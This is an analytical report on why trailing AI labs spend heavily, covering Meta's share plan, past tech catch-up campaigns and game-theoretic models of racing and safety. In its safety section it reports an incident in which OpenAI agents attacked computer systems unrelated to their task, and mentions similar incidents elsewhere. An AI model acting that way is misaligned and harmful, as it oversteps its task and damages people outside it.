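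Meta said it would use the new shares to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies without reducing anyone's voting power. It also wanted to be ready before its competitors used up investors' money, and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had raised large sums or soon would. Another purpose was to help Zuckerberg pay a proposed California tax on billionaires. Without the new shares, selling enough stock to pay the tax could have cut his voting power to about 53%, according to *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026).

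Meta didn't need non-voting shares to preserve Zuckerberg's voting majority while it raised money. Gerut reports that the company could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary shares before he lost that majority. But if his voting power had first fallen to 53%, it could have sold less than $200 billion at the same share price. California's proposed billionaire tax and the AI budget together could therefore have threatened his majority. Voters then rejected the tax, with 52.9% against it in an early count, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

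Zuckerberg negotiated with a committee of three directors for eight months. The committee met 33 times, and at one point the directors discussed resigning. In August he asked for 20 new shares for every existing one, plus a pay package, and the committee called the request "excessive" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). The directors did bargain with him, but over his shares and pay, not the AI budget.

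Under the final terms, Zuckerberg can immediately sell 20% of his Class C shares without giving up any votes. Each quarter that he stays in a full-time leadership role, another 2.5% become available to sell on the same terms, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). After eight years, he could sell all the Class C shares from this first distribution, which make up half his stake. If he did, and nothing else changed, he would own 6.7% of Meta and still have 60.6% of the votes.

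Two pension funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware on October 27 to block the plan. They say Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any issue of new voting shares. Similar lawsuits have worked before. Facebook proposed non-voting shares in 2016, in a statement called *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term*, and dropped the idea the following year, days before a trial.

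### How a founder's ambition could raise the budget

A founder who hates being behind can have the same effect on spending as a losing penalty. Suppose Zuckerberg would give up $1 billion a year of his own money to avoid running a company that trails in AI. Since he owns 13.4% of Meta, he loses $1 billion when the company loses about $7.5 billion. He would therefore spend as if staying behind cost Meta about $7.5 billion a year, on top of any real damage. If he owned 6.7%, the figure would be about $15 billion.

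Zuckerberg's dislike of trailing can be added to L, the yearly loss from being behind, in the extended version of the 2005 model by Aghion and colleagues. In the earlier example, a laggard outspends a level firm once L exceeds 1.25 times the leader's profit. If the leader earned $20 billion a year, L would have to exceed $25 billion. If Meta faced no other loss, then given his stake in the company, his dislike of trailing would have to be worth more than $3.4 billion a year to him personally. That is a lot, even for someone so rich, but if his stake were half as large, the amount needed would also be half as large.

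Overconfidence could explain why a founder's budget is large, but not why a setback would increase it. In the example with a $100 billion prize, a firm two years behind shouldn't spend $10 billion to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points. A founder who expected a gain of 15 points would spend the money, but the same optimism would also make him spend more when the company was level with its rivals.

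Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, tested whether overconfident chief executives innovate more. They counted executives as overconfident for keeping stock options that a cautious person, with most of their wealth already dependent on the company, would have cashed in. In large American companies between 1980 and 1994, the arrival of an overconfident chief executive went with a 25% to 35% rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The increase was larger in more competitive industries.

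*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) used a similar measure, and another based on press coverage, to study companies from 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents for a given research budget, but the gain in innovation appeared only in innovative industries.

AI is competitive and innovative, so these results suggest that a confident founder could be good for an AI lab. But companies that want to innovate may also choose confident leaders. The options measure doesn't work well for Zuckerberg, because a founder may hold on to shares to keep control, whatever he thinks of the company's prospects.

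### Do companies with extra-vote shares invest more?

Research on dual-class companies gives little support to the idea that voting control raises investment. In a 2004 working paper on American dual-class companies, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that companies tended to spend more on capex, research and advertising when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when insiders held more of the votes. They suggested that managers who are safe in their jobs can put in less effort.

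*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) used stock market valuations of companies' decisions to study whether insiders spent shareholders' money well. The more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity, the less an extra dollar of cash was worth to outside shareholders and the less capital spending added to the company's value. Companies with a wider gap also paid their chief executives more, and their managers more often made acquisitions that reduced the company's value.

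Meta's gap is 47 percentage points, and it would grow to 54 if Zuckerberg sold half his stake under the new plan. The 2009 study is therefore a reason to worry about how well Meta spends its money, but not evidence that the gap makes it spend more. Both studies also report averages across many industries in the 1990s and early 2000s, so they can't rule out that a few ambitious founders used the same freedom to invest far more than a hired manager would.

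### Putting more money into a bad decision

Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people invest more in a failing course of action because they chose it. The standard example is Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which 240 business students played an executive at a fictional company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done either well or badly and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

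| | Chosen division did badly | Chosen division did well |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

The table shows the average amount given to the division chosen first. Students gave a struggling division almost 40% more if they had chosen it themselves than if they hadn't. Both groups saw the same bad results, so a belief that weak divisions need more research can't by itself explain the difference. Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of many later studies also found that personal responsibility made people more likely to keep investing.

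Companies can break this pattern by replacing the person in charge. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers left. Meta's other shareholders can't replace Zuckerberg as chief executive, because he controls most of the votes.

Meta's response to Llama 4 fits Staw's experiment only partly. Zuckerberg had backed Llama, and he put more money into AI after Llama 4 disappointed. But he also hired new leaders, rebuilt the team and stopped offering the company's best model for download. Someone defending an earlier decision would probably have changed less.

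### The metaverse as a test

Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, is a better match. He renamed the company after it in 2021. Reality Labs, the division building it, lost about $10 billion that year. Its annual losses grew every year through 2025 and totaled roughly $77 billion over those five years.

Founder control might have let Meta invest patiently in something the stock market undervalued, or it might have protected an expensive mistake. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Meta to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year, reduce capex by at least $5 billion and cut a fifth of its staff. Later that week, after Meta forecast higher costs, its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs in November, and capex fell the following year. Investors without a majority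 could therefore still influence him, but not on the project he cared about most. Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, lost $16 billion in 2023, more than three times Gerstner's limit.

The results so far favour the view that this was a mistake. To earn 8% a year on $77 billion, Reality Labs would need to make more than $6 billion in profit every year, permanently, which is almost three times its revenue in 2025. The best argument for patience is that its smart glasses put Meta ahead of competitors in a new kind of device. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that he expected the division's results to improve and to be "trending towards profitability", according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The glasses may eventually repay some of the money, but they are a different product from the virtual worlds Zuckerberg described in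 2021.

But investors were also unhappy in 2022 about Meta's spending on AI chips, which later helped it recommend videos and train its models. A board that answered to them might have cut both the bad investment and the good one.

Failure also became visible faster in AI than in the metaverse. No other company had a successful metaverse, so Zuckerberg could keep believing that customers would come to Meta's. When Llama 4 disappointed, better models were already on sale. This competition gave him a reason to admit failure that his shareholders couldn't, and he began looking for a new approach the same month. The AI chips also have other uses if the models fail, which was much less true of virtual reality research.

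### Heavy spending without founder control

Companies can make enormous investments in AI data centres without being controlled by a founder. Microsoft and Amazon both spent more on capex than Meta in 2025, and no founder holds a majority of the votes at either company. Both give every share one vote, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has roughly a tenth of the votes and is no longer chief executive.

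However, Microsoft and Amazon could count on demand from their cloud customers. Meta had no comparable business when Zuckerberg made his commitment, so it depended much more on models he hadn't seen. A hired chief executive might have found that harder to defend to a board, especially after losing tens of billions on the metaverse. Founder control may therefore affect a company's willingness to bet on its own models more than the size of its capex.

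Founder control can also hold spending back. Rijo reports that Zuckerberg told the committee he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. He seems willing to accept a small reduction, because Meta launched an offering of $22.5 billion of voting shares in 2026, along with preferred stock. At $600 each, the voting shares would lower his share of the votes by only about 0.4 percentage points. But if the Delaware court blocks the non-voting shares, he may have to choose between keeping his voting power and raising the hundreds of billions of dollars that Meta expects to need.

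## Earlier catch-up campaigns by technology companies

Rich technology companies spent heavily to catch up with rivals long before the AI race, and most of those campaigns ended many years ago. The table lists eight campaigns with different outcomes. Companies rarely publish the full cost of a campaign, so some figures cover only part of the spending.

| Campaign | Gap at the start | Known cost | Result |
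|---|---|---|---|
| RCA against IBM in mainframes, 1964–1971 | Eight months behind IBM's System/360, with a small share | $490 million lost | Sold its customers to Univac |
| Microsoft against Netscape in browsers, from 1995 | Seven months, then 5% of use against more than 80% | More than $100 million a year | Took the lead by 1998 |
| Microsoft against Google in search, from 2009 (Bing) | 8% of US searches against 65% | About $14 billion of losses in four years | Kept a small share |
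| Microsoft against Amazon in cloud computing, from 2010 | Four years | Not published | Lasting second place |
| Microsoft in smartphones, 2010–2017 | Three years behind the iPhone | $7.5 billion Nokia write-down, plus other losses | Quit |
| Google+ against Facebook, 2011–2019 | Seven years and 750 million users | Not published | Closed |
| Intel in mobile chips, 2012–2016 | A competing design was in about 95% of smartphones | $7.3 billion lost in 2013 and 2014 | Quit phone processors |
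| Facebook against TikTok in short video, from 2018 | TikTok was already popular worldwide | At one point, $500 million of revenue a quarter | Lasting competitor |

### How Microsoft overtook Netscape

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software to run inside the browser. Such software would work on any computer, so people would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and expected little direct income from it, so its incentive to compete came almost entirely from the losing penalty, the harm it would suffer if Netscape won.

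Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and about $30 million marketing it, according to the findings in the US government's antitrust case, posted by the Berkman Klein Center. That was only about 1% of its revenue. The number of developers on the browser grew from five or six in early 1995 to more than 1,000 in 1999.

By late 1997, reviewers were about evenly split between Internet Explorer and Navigator. But in an internal review in 1998, Microsoft called its latest version "fundamentally not compelling", and the judge found that better quality alone would have won Microsoft far fewer users than it gained. Microsoft also made computer manufacturers install Internet Explorer. It gave AOL, the largest internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL favoured Internet Explorer over Navigator.

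These deals worked because so many people were going online for the first time. Suppose 20 million people use browsers and 5% of them use Internet Explorer. If 60 million more people go online and 65% of them use the browser that comes with their computer or internet service, Internet Explorer reaches 50% without any Netscape users switching. Its actual share rose from about 5% in early 1996 to around 50% in late summer 1998, according to the findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006).

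An appeals court ruled in 2001 that many of Microsoft's restrictions on computer manufacturers and internet providers were illegal. Microsoft's campaign is therefore a poor guide to what a trailing company can achieve legally.

After winning the browser war, Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and took five years to release the next version. A company that had been spending mainly to remove a threat would be expected to slow down like this. Google's capital spending, by contrast, kept rising after the company returned to the frontier in November 2025.

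### Why the old business got in the way

Windows gave Microsoft the money and distribution to beat Netscape, but it also limited what Microsoft could do with its victory. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) explains this by distinguishing assets a company can duplicate from those its businesses have to share. A company can give a new business its own engineers and offices, but both businesses still share one reputation.

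Microsoft set up a separate internet division, which grew to 4,500 people. To catch Netscape, the division wanted its browser to work on old versions of Windows and on Apple's computers, but the Windows managers wanted the browser to give people a reason to buy the new Windows 95. The AOL deal also hurt MSN, Microsoft's own online service, and many MSN employees quit over the next year.

Microsoft's senior managers sided with the browser team while Netscape was a threat. Once the threat had passed, they put the browser under the Windows division, and many of the people who wanted to build internet businesses left. Microsoft then had little part in the most profitable new internet businesses, such as search and social networks.

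IBM had gone through something similar with the personal computer in the 1980s. It created an independent division that moved quickly and used other companies' parts and software. The division would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But IBM's mainframe customers also began buying its PCs, and problems with the PCs made them worry about the quality of IBM's other products. IBM made the division coordinate with the rest of the company, which slowed it down, and IBM lost control of the PC's technical standards.

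Bresnahan and colleagues don't conclude that either company made a mistake. Windows and Office were so profitable that protecting them may have been the best choice. The two histories are detailed, but we can't tell from them how often this kind of conflict defeats a catch-up attempt, because both companies eventually put the old business first.

The theory fits Google before ChatGPT well. Google was worried about its reputation, and it couldn't give its chatbot a separate reputation. If the chatbot made things up, people might trust Google's search engine less. Gemini and Google's cloud customers also compete for the same chips, but Google can eventually make more of them.

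### Two lasting challengers

Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and Microsoft's competing service, Azure, opened commercially in 2010. At first Azure had the problem Bresnahan and colleagues describe. Microsoft built it around Windows, and customers couldn't run a standard version of Linux, a free competitor to Windows, until 2012. But this time Microsoft went on to put the newer business first, welcoming Linux and dropping "Windows" from the service's name in 2014.

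Azure brought in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, compared with about $116 billion for Amazon's cloud. When Azure opened, most large companies already bought software from Microsoft, and few had moved much of their computing to any cloud. Microsoft could therefore sell to customers who were new to the cloud, as it had with the browser. Its yearly capital spending rose from about $2 billion in 2010 to more than $8 billion in 2016, though Azure accounted for only part of that.

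Facebook tried twice to catch up with TikTok. In November 2018 it launched Lasso, a separate short-video app, and closed it in July 2020 after it attracted few users. The next month it launched Reels, a similar product, inside Instagram in more than 50 countries. Reels caught on, which suggests that access to Instagram's users mattered a lot. India's ban on TikTok in June 2020 also helped, because it removed the leader from one of its largest markets.

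Reels initially reduced Meta's income because people watched it instead of posts that carried more profitable ads. In October 2022, Zuckerberg put the cost at more than $500 million a quarter. Three years later, Reels was earning more than $50 billion a year. Meta had accepted a temporary loss in its main business to keep users who might otherwise have gone to TikTok. It may face the same choice again if its Muse agent starts to replace advertising.

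### RCA and the customers it couldn't move

RCA, which made televisions and owned the NBC network, was far richer than most start-ups when it challenged IBM. Time reported in the 1960s that RCA's chairman, David Sarnoff, was stepping up his effort to win a share of the computer market just after six years of losses. By 1971, computers took about 35% of RCA's research centre budget but brought in only 10% of the company's revenue, according to Business Week's *When companies stop making computers* (1976).

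RCA tried to make it easy for IBM's customers to switch to its computers. Its Spectra 70 machines could use some of the same instructions as IBM's, but differences between the operating systems still made programs hard to transfer, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 17th*. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2026) recounts that RCA's market share stayed below 10% and that keeping up grew more expensive. RCA left the computer business in September 1971.

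RCA mainly had its customer relationships left to sell. The computer maker Univac paid $70 million for about 1,000 installed systems and agreed to pay another $30 million to $60 million over five years, according to Datamation's *Yes RCA Users, There Is a Santa Claus* (1972). The total was 20% to 27% of the $490 million RCA had lost. Univac expected to lose 30% to 50% of the installations to competitors. RCA had turned down an offer $10 million higher, perhaps because customers might have sued if the other buyer had failed to support them.

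RCA also kept most of its researchers. Some computer designers moved to its television business, where they helped develop a successful new set. Leaving computers let the research centre put more money and people into VideoDisc, a system for playing recorded films. RCA's head of research said in 1976 that the company probably couldn't have done this in time if it had stayed in computers. But RCA abandoned VideoDisc in 1984 after losing about $580 million.

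General Electric and Xerox also failed to challenge IBM. General Electric sold its computer divisions in 1970. Xerox paid more than $950 million in stock for a computer maker in 1969 and announced in 1975 that it would stop making mainframes, according to Time's *Business*. All three companies had profits from other products, so they probably didn't fail mainly for lack of money. IBM's customers had spent years writing programs for its machines and would have had to rewrite many of them to switch to another company's.

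### Microsoft and Intel in phones

Microsoft had sold software for early smartphones, but it didn't release a modern competitor to the iPhone until late 2010. By then developers were writing apps mainly for Apple's phones and Google's Android. Windows phones had fewer apps, so few people bought them, which in turn led few developers to write apps for them.

Microsoft increased its spending on phones in April 2014, when it completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business for more than $7 billion, although Windows phones had only about 3% of the market. Fifteen months later it took a $7.5 billion write-down on the purchase, an accounting charge for an asset that is worth less than the company paid (Microsoft (2015)). It also announced 7,800 job cuts, mostly in phones, according to eWeek's *$7.5 Billion Nokia Write-Down Slashes Microsoft's Q4 Earnings* (2015). In the same results, Microsoft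 reported that its cloud products for businesses, including online versions of Office, were bringing in more than $8 billion a year.

Steve Ballmer, the chief executive who agreed to buy Nokia's phone business, left before the deal closed, and his successor, Satya Nadella, cut Microsoft's losses. This fits the finding that banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers left. Microsoft saved little of the phone business, but it brought Office to iPhones and Android phones, so it could earn money from phones without making them.

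Intel's processors dominated personal computers, but most phones and tablets used chips based on designs from the British company Arm. From late 2013 Intel paid device makers to cover the extra cost of using its chips, according to AnandTech's *Intel Reports Record Q4 And Full Year Revenue*. Its mobile division lost $3.1 billion in 2013 and $4.2 billion in 2014. In the last quarter of 2014 the subsidies were so large that the division reported revenue of minus $6 million, according to Fierce Network's *Intel racks up $4.2B in mobile losses in 2014*.

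Intel aimed to get its chips into 40 million tablets in 2014 and reached 46 million. Its mobile division's loss works out to about $91 per tablet, though some of the money went on phone chips and research. The PC division, which earned $14.63 billion that year according to Notebookcheck, could easily cover the loss. But the subsidies didn't give device makers a lasting reason to choose Intel.

*Intel Shifts Mobile Focus From Market Share to Profits, Cost Savings* (Burt, 2015) reports that Intel's managers said in January 2015 that they would put profit ahead of market share. The company merged its mobile and PC groups soon afterwards and cancelled its main phone processors in 2016. It kept making modems, the chips that connect phones to a network, and sold most of that business to Apple for $1 billion in 2019.

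Whether Intel fits the discouragement prediction depends on which years we look at. In 2013 and 2014 it was far behind and spending heavily, as Meta was in 2025. By 2016 it had given up. The exit doesn't prove the prediction, since nobody knows what Intel would have spent if it had been level with its competitors. But it does show that a rich company that is behind can spend heavily for a few years and still give up.

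### Google+ and Bing

Google launched its social network, Google+, in June 2011 and promoted it through Gmail, YouTube and search. Larry Page, then chief executive, reportedly tied a quarter of every employee's bonus to the company's success in social products. Google+ quickly signed up millions of people, but their friends were still posting on Facebook. In 2018, after finding a flaw that had exposed private data, Google announced that it would close the consumer version and said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. The most valuable part of Google+ to survive was Google Photos, which Google had made a separate product in 2015.

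Bing seemed to have better prospects, because trying another search engine takes only seconds. Microsoft made it the default in its own browser, but people had little reason to leave Google, which many of them preferred. Google also paid Apple and others to be the default on their devices. The Microsoft division that included Bing and MSN lost about $14 billion in the four years to June 2013. Of that, $6.2 billion was a write-down, mostly on an advertising company Microsoft had bought.

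Microsoft kept Bing going, and said in 2015 that it had become profitable. In 2024 a US judge found that Bing handled about 6% of searches, against almost 90% for Google. Even a small share is valuable, since Microsoft estimated in 2023 that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in $2 billion a year. Bing also gave Microsoft a product to which it could add OpenAI's technology in February 2023, when Google had no chatbot on the market, though Bing's share of searches barely changed afterward.

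A long, unprofitable effort can therefore leave a company with a useful business without threatening the leader. Whether Microsoft's search effort was worth the money depends on what the company would have lost by depending on Google, which nobody can observe.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

The table compares the eight campaigns on four conditions that might explain why some did better than others.

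| Campaign | Did it control distribution? | Could it win users easily? | Was the product still changing? | Could it reuse what it built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Yes, through Windows | Yes, most were new | Yes | Yes, in Windows |
| Azure | Yes, through business sales | Yes, few had chosen a cloud | Yes | Yes, data centres |
| Reels | Yes, through Instagram | Yes, people could use both | Partly | Yes, for recommendations |
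| Bing | On PCs, but rarely on phones | Switching was easy, but few saw a reason | Little | Yes, later for AI |
| Google+ | Yes, through Google's products | No, their friends were elsewhere | Little | Partly, in Photos |
| Microsoft phones | Partly, through Nokia | No, apps were missing | Little | Little |
| Intel mobile chips | No, it paid device makers | No, its chips cost more to use | Little | Partly, in modems |
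| RCA mainframes | No | No, programs were hard to move | Little | Partly, in televisions |

Distribution helped, but it wasn't enough for a company to catch up. Google+ and Bing reached huge numbers of people through products they already used, but most of them still preferred the leader. In the three most successful campaigns, the company controlled distribution, and many customers were new or could easily add a second product.

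Companies also had a better chance of catching up when the product was still changing. Microsoft entered browsers and cloud computing before customers had settled on how to use them. RCA, by contrast, had to match a design that IBM had already made the standard. Reusable assets seem to have less effect on whether a company wins than on how much it loses if it fails.

These judgements are easier to make now than at the time. In 2010 Microsoft could have argued that most people hadn't yet bought a smartphone, so the market was as open as the browser market had been in 1995. A fair test would rate each campaign's chances using only what was known before the result.

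These eight famous campaigns aren't a random sample either. They leave out companies that saw a rival's success and decided not to compete, because people rarely write about products that a company never built. Apple, for example, never launched a general search engine to rival Google's, and took Google's payments instead.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

By these conditions, Google and Meta are better placed than RCA or Intel was. Both can offer AI to billions of people through their existing products, developers can change models easily, and the product is still changing as chatbots turn into agents. But Google can't copy Microsoft's methods, because in September 2025 a US court barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini app.

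xAI has less control over distribution, since X reaches far fewer people than Google's or Meta's products. SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor, whose coding tools many programmers already used, resembles Microsoft's purchase of Nokia, because both buyers wanted a way to reach customers who weren't choosing their products. But Nokia's phone sales were falling when Microsoft bought the business, and Cursor was growing quickly.

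The earlier campaigns are least comparable to the AI labs' in cost. Microsoft spent about $130 million a year developing and marketing Internet Explorer, and Meta's capex forecast for 2026 is at least a thousand times that. Even Intel's mobile losses in 2014 were less than 8% of its revenue, whereas Meta's capex reached 54% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier companies could fail to catch up without endangering their main businesses, but Meta may not be able to if its spending keeps growing faster than its income.

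AI models also keep improving much faster than browsers did. Once Internet Explorer was about as good as Navigator, Microsoft could rely on distribution and let quality stagnate for years. An AI lab that catches up has to keep improving its models or it will soon fall behind again, as Google and Meta both did within months.

An AI lab that fails can recover more of its money than RCA did, at least while chips are scarce. RCA recovered about a quarter of its losses at best, and only by selling its customer base to a competitor. SpaceX can rent chips to Anthropic while still owning them, and train Grok on the rest.

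## Catch-up spending, safety practice and proposals to slow development

RCA and Intel mostly risked their shareholders' money when they tried to catch up. An AI lab in a hurry can also put other people at risk, because testing a model for dangerous abilities and fixing any problems found takes time.

### What labs did while they were behind

The clearest sign of a trailing lab accepting more risk comes from Google. In January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI products. That April, Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and that more senior executives had decided to launch. Google had held back its chatbots while OpenAI released one, so loosening its standard may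 only have brought Google into line with OpenAI.

The evidence from safety documents is less clear. Labs usually publish a report on how they tested a new model and what dangers they found. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI promised to be open about how they handle severe risks. For four releases the following year, labs published the report late or not at all.

| Release | Date in 2025 | Safety report |
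|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | February 2 | 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | 22 days later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None, because OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | 42 days later |

xAI also missed its own May deadline for a final safety policy by more than three months. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were both at or close to the top of the rankings when they came out, and OpenAI was a leader. These delays look more like a rush among labs that were close together than like corner-cutting by labs that were far behind.

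Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, by contrast, had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). If so, Meta gave up months of the agent's use while it was behind other labs. However, he made the claim in a post arguing that labs can be trusted to set their own pace, so he had a reason to stress it.

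Independent safety grades roughly follow the ranking of the labs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google got a C, while xAI and Meta, the two labs that FutureSearch considered clearly behind at the time, got no better than a D. But Meta had received an F in December 2024, before Llama 4 disappointed, so its grade rose after the setback. The institute changed its criteria between editions, which makes the rise hard to interpret, but there is no sign that falling behind lowered Meta's standards.

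Lasting differences between the companies may explain more. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk has always marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals.

Leading labs have broken promises too. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, but Fortune reported a year later that the research team never got it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate, according to Time. In the most alarming incident of that summer, a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, as Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

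### Why a trailing lab might cut safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a theoretical reason to expect a developer that is behind to take less care. In the paper's model, each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level.

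Suppose two teams each know only their own ability, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If all abilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each team's best choice is a safety level of half its ability. A team with an ability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with an ability of 0.4 chooses 0.2.

The weaker team is less careful because it has more to gain from cutting safety. Suppose both teams start at a safety level of 0.3. Against a rival that follows the model's strategy, the stronger team is already certain to win, so cutting safety would only make its AI more dangerous. The weaker team has a 20% chance of winning. If it cuts safety to 0.2, that chance rises to 40%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 6% to 8%.

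The weaker team still loses, because both teams have cut safety and the stronger one has kept its advantage. The danger comes from the winner, which has given up more than half of its safety to guard against a rival whose ability it doesn't know.

If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.4 it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and with a lead of 0.1 it chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A trailing team that nearly catches up therefore makes the race much more dangerous, even if it never wins. If the teams were less hostile, and each minded a rival's safe success only half as much as a disaster, the same lead would allow twice as much safety.

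OpenAI's policy reflects a mild form of this pressure. In April 2025 the company said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

In the model, there is a single race with one winner, and any gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. In reality, a trailing lab's AI system can also do damage, and a lab can lose customers or face lawsuits if its product is unsafe. Good safety work may also help a lab sell agents, since companies won't give unreliable agents access to their systems.

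### When a disaster would hurt every lab

In Armstrong et al.'s model, teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can. Two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Only progress at the frontier creates danger, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

Competition makes these firms develop the technology further than they otherwise would. Under one set of numbers, firms whose income didn't depend on their rank would stop at 1.0 on the paper's technology scale. When rank matters, the leading firm stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. That assumes each firm sees immediately when its rival stops. If firms find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

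A firm in this model can fall behind only by stopping first, and then it can never catch up. The paper is therefore about whether a leader would risk stopping.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The danger depends on how far the best AI model is ahead of safety research. In the paper's cooperative strategy, the firm behind always goes at full speed, because its progress earns it money and adds no danger until it passes the leader. This is the opposite of the discouragement prediction, but the paper assumes that development costs nothing, so the firm behind has no spending to cut.

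The leader may pause and let its rival catch up. The two firms' behaviour once they are level depends on the risk of disaster, on how quickly safety research advances (g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed), and on how strongly a firm's profit rises with its own progress (α) and falls with its rival's (β). The paper represents the risk as a single constant rate.

- If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
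- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, and the cooperative strategy is.
- Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, which makes cooperation easier.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models identical labs that each choose what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins every lab. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a published scenario, so the results illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

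| Case | Compute spent on research | Time to superhuman AI researchers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

No lab in these cases starts behind, but the first two rows suggest what could happen if a third lab caught up with two leaders. They overstate the effect, because a trailing lab already puts some pressure on the leaders. Under Gan's formula for the prize, a lab also has more reason to hurry after it draws level. Arriving a month sooner raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points if it is level with two rivals, and by about 1.1 points if it is a year behind them.

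### The proposals to pace the frontier

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the OpenAI incident showed what a more capable group of agents might do. Under what he calls "pacing", companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

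Under his three-step plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea of an industry-wide slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg rejected it on September 15. He argued that labs already have a strong reason to make agents safe, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also mentioned legal liability and said labs should use most of their compute to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

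His argument works best for faults that customers notice. An agent that books the wrong flight will lose users, but one that serves its owner well while attacking someone else's computers may not. In the shared-risk models, a lab also bears only part of the damage it causes, so it has an incentive to go too fast.

In *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, Barmann (2026) attributes Zuckerberg's refusal to Meta's need to catch up. A slowdown would have kept Meta in a poor position. But Google and xAI were also trailing or had only just caught up, and their leaders backed Amodei. Musk's company also earned billions by renting chips to Anthropic, so it had less to lose if Grok stayed behind. Zuckerberg repeated his refusal in October, when Muse Wonder had just brought Meta close to the top, which counts a little against Barmann's explanation.

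Leading labs have their own reasons to favour a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

### Can one company defeat a slowdown?

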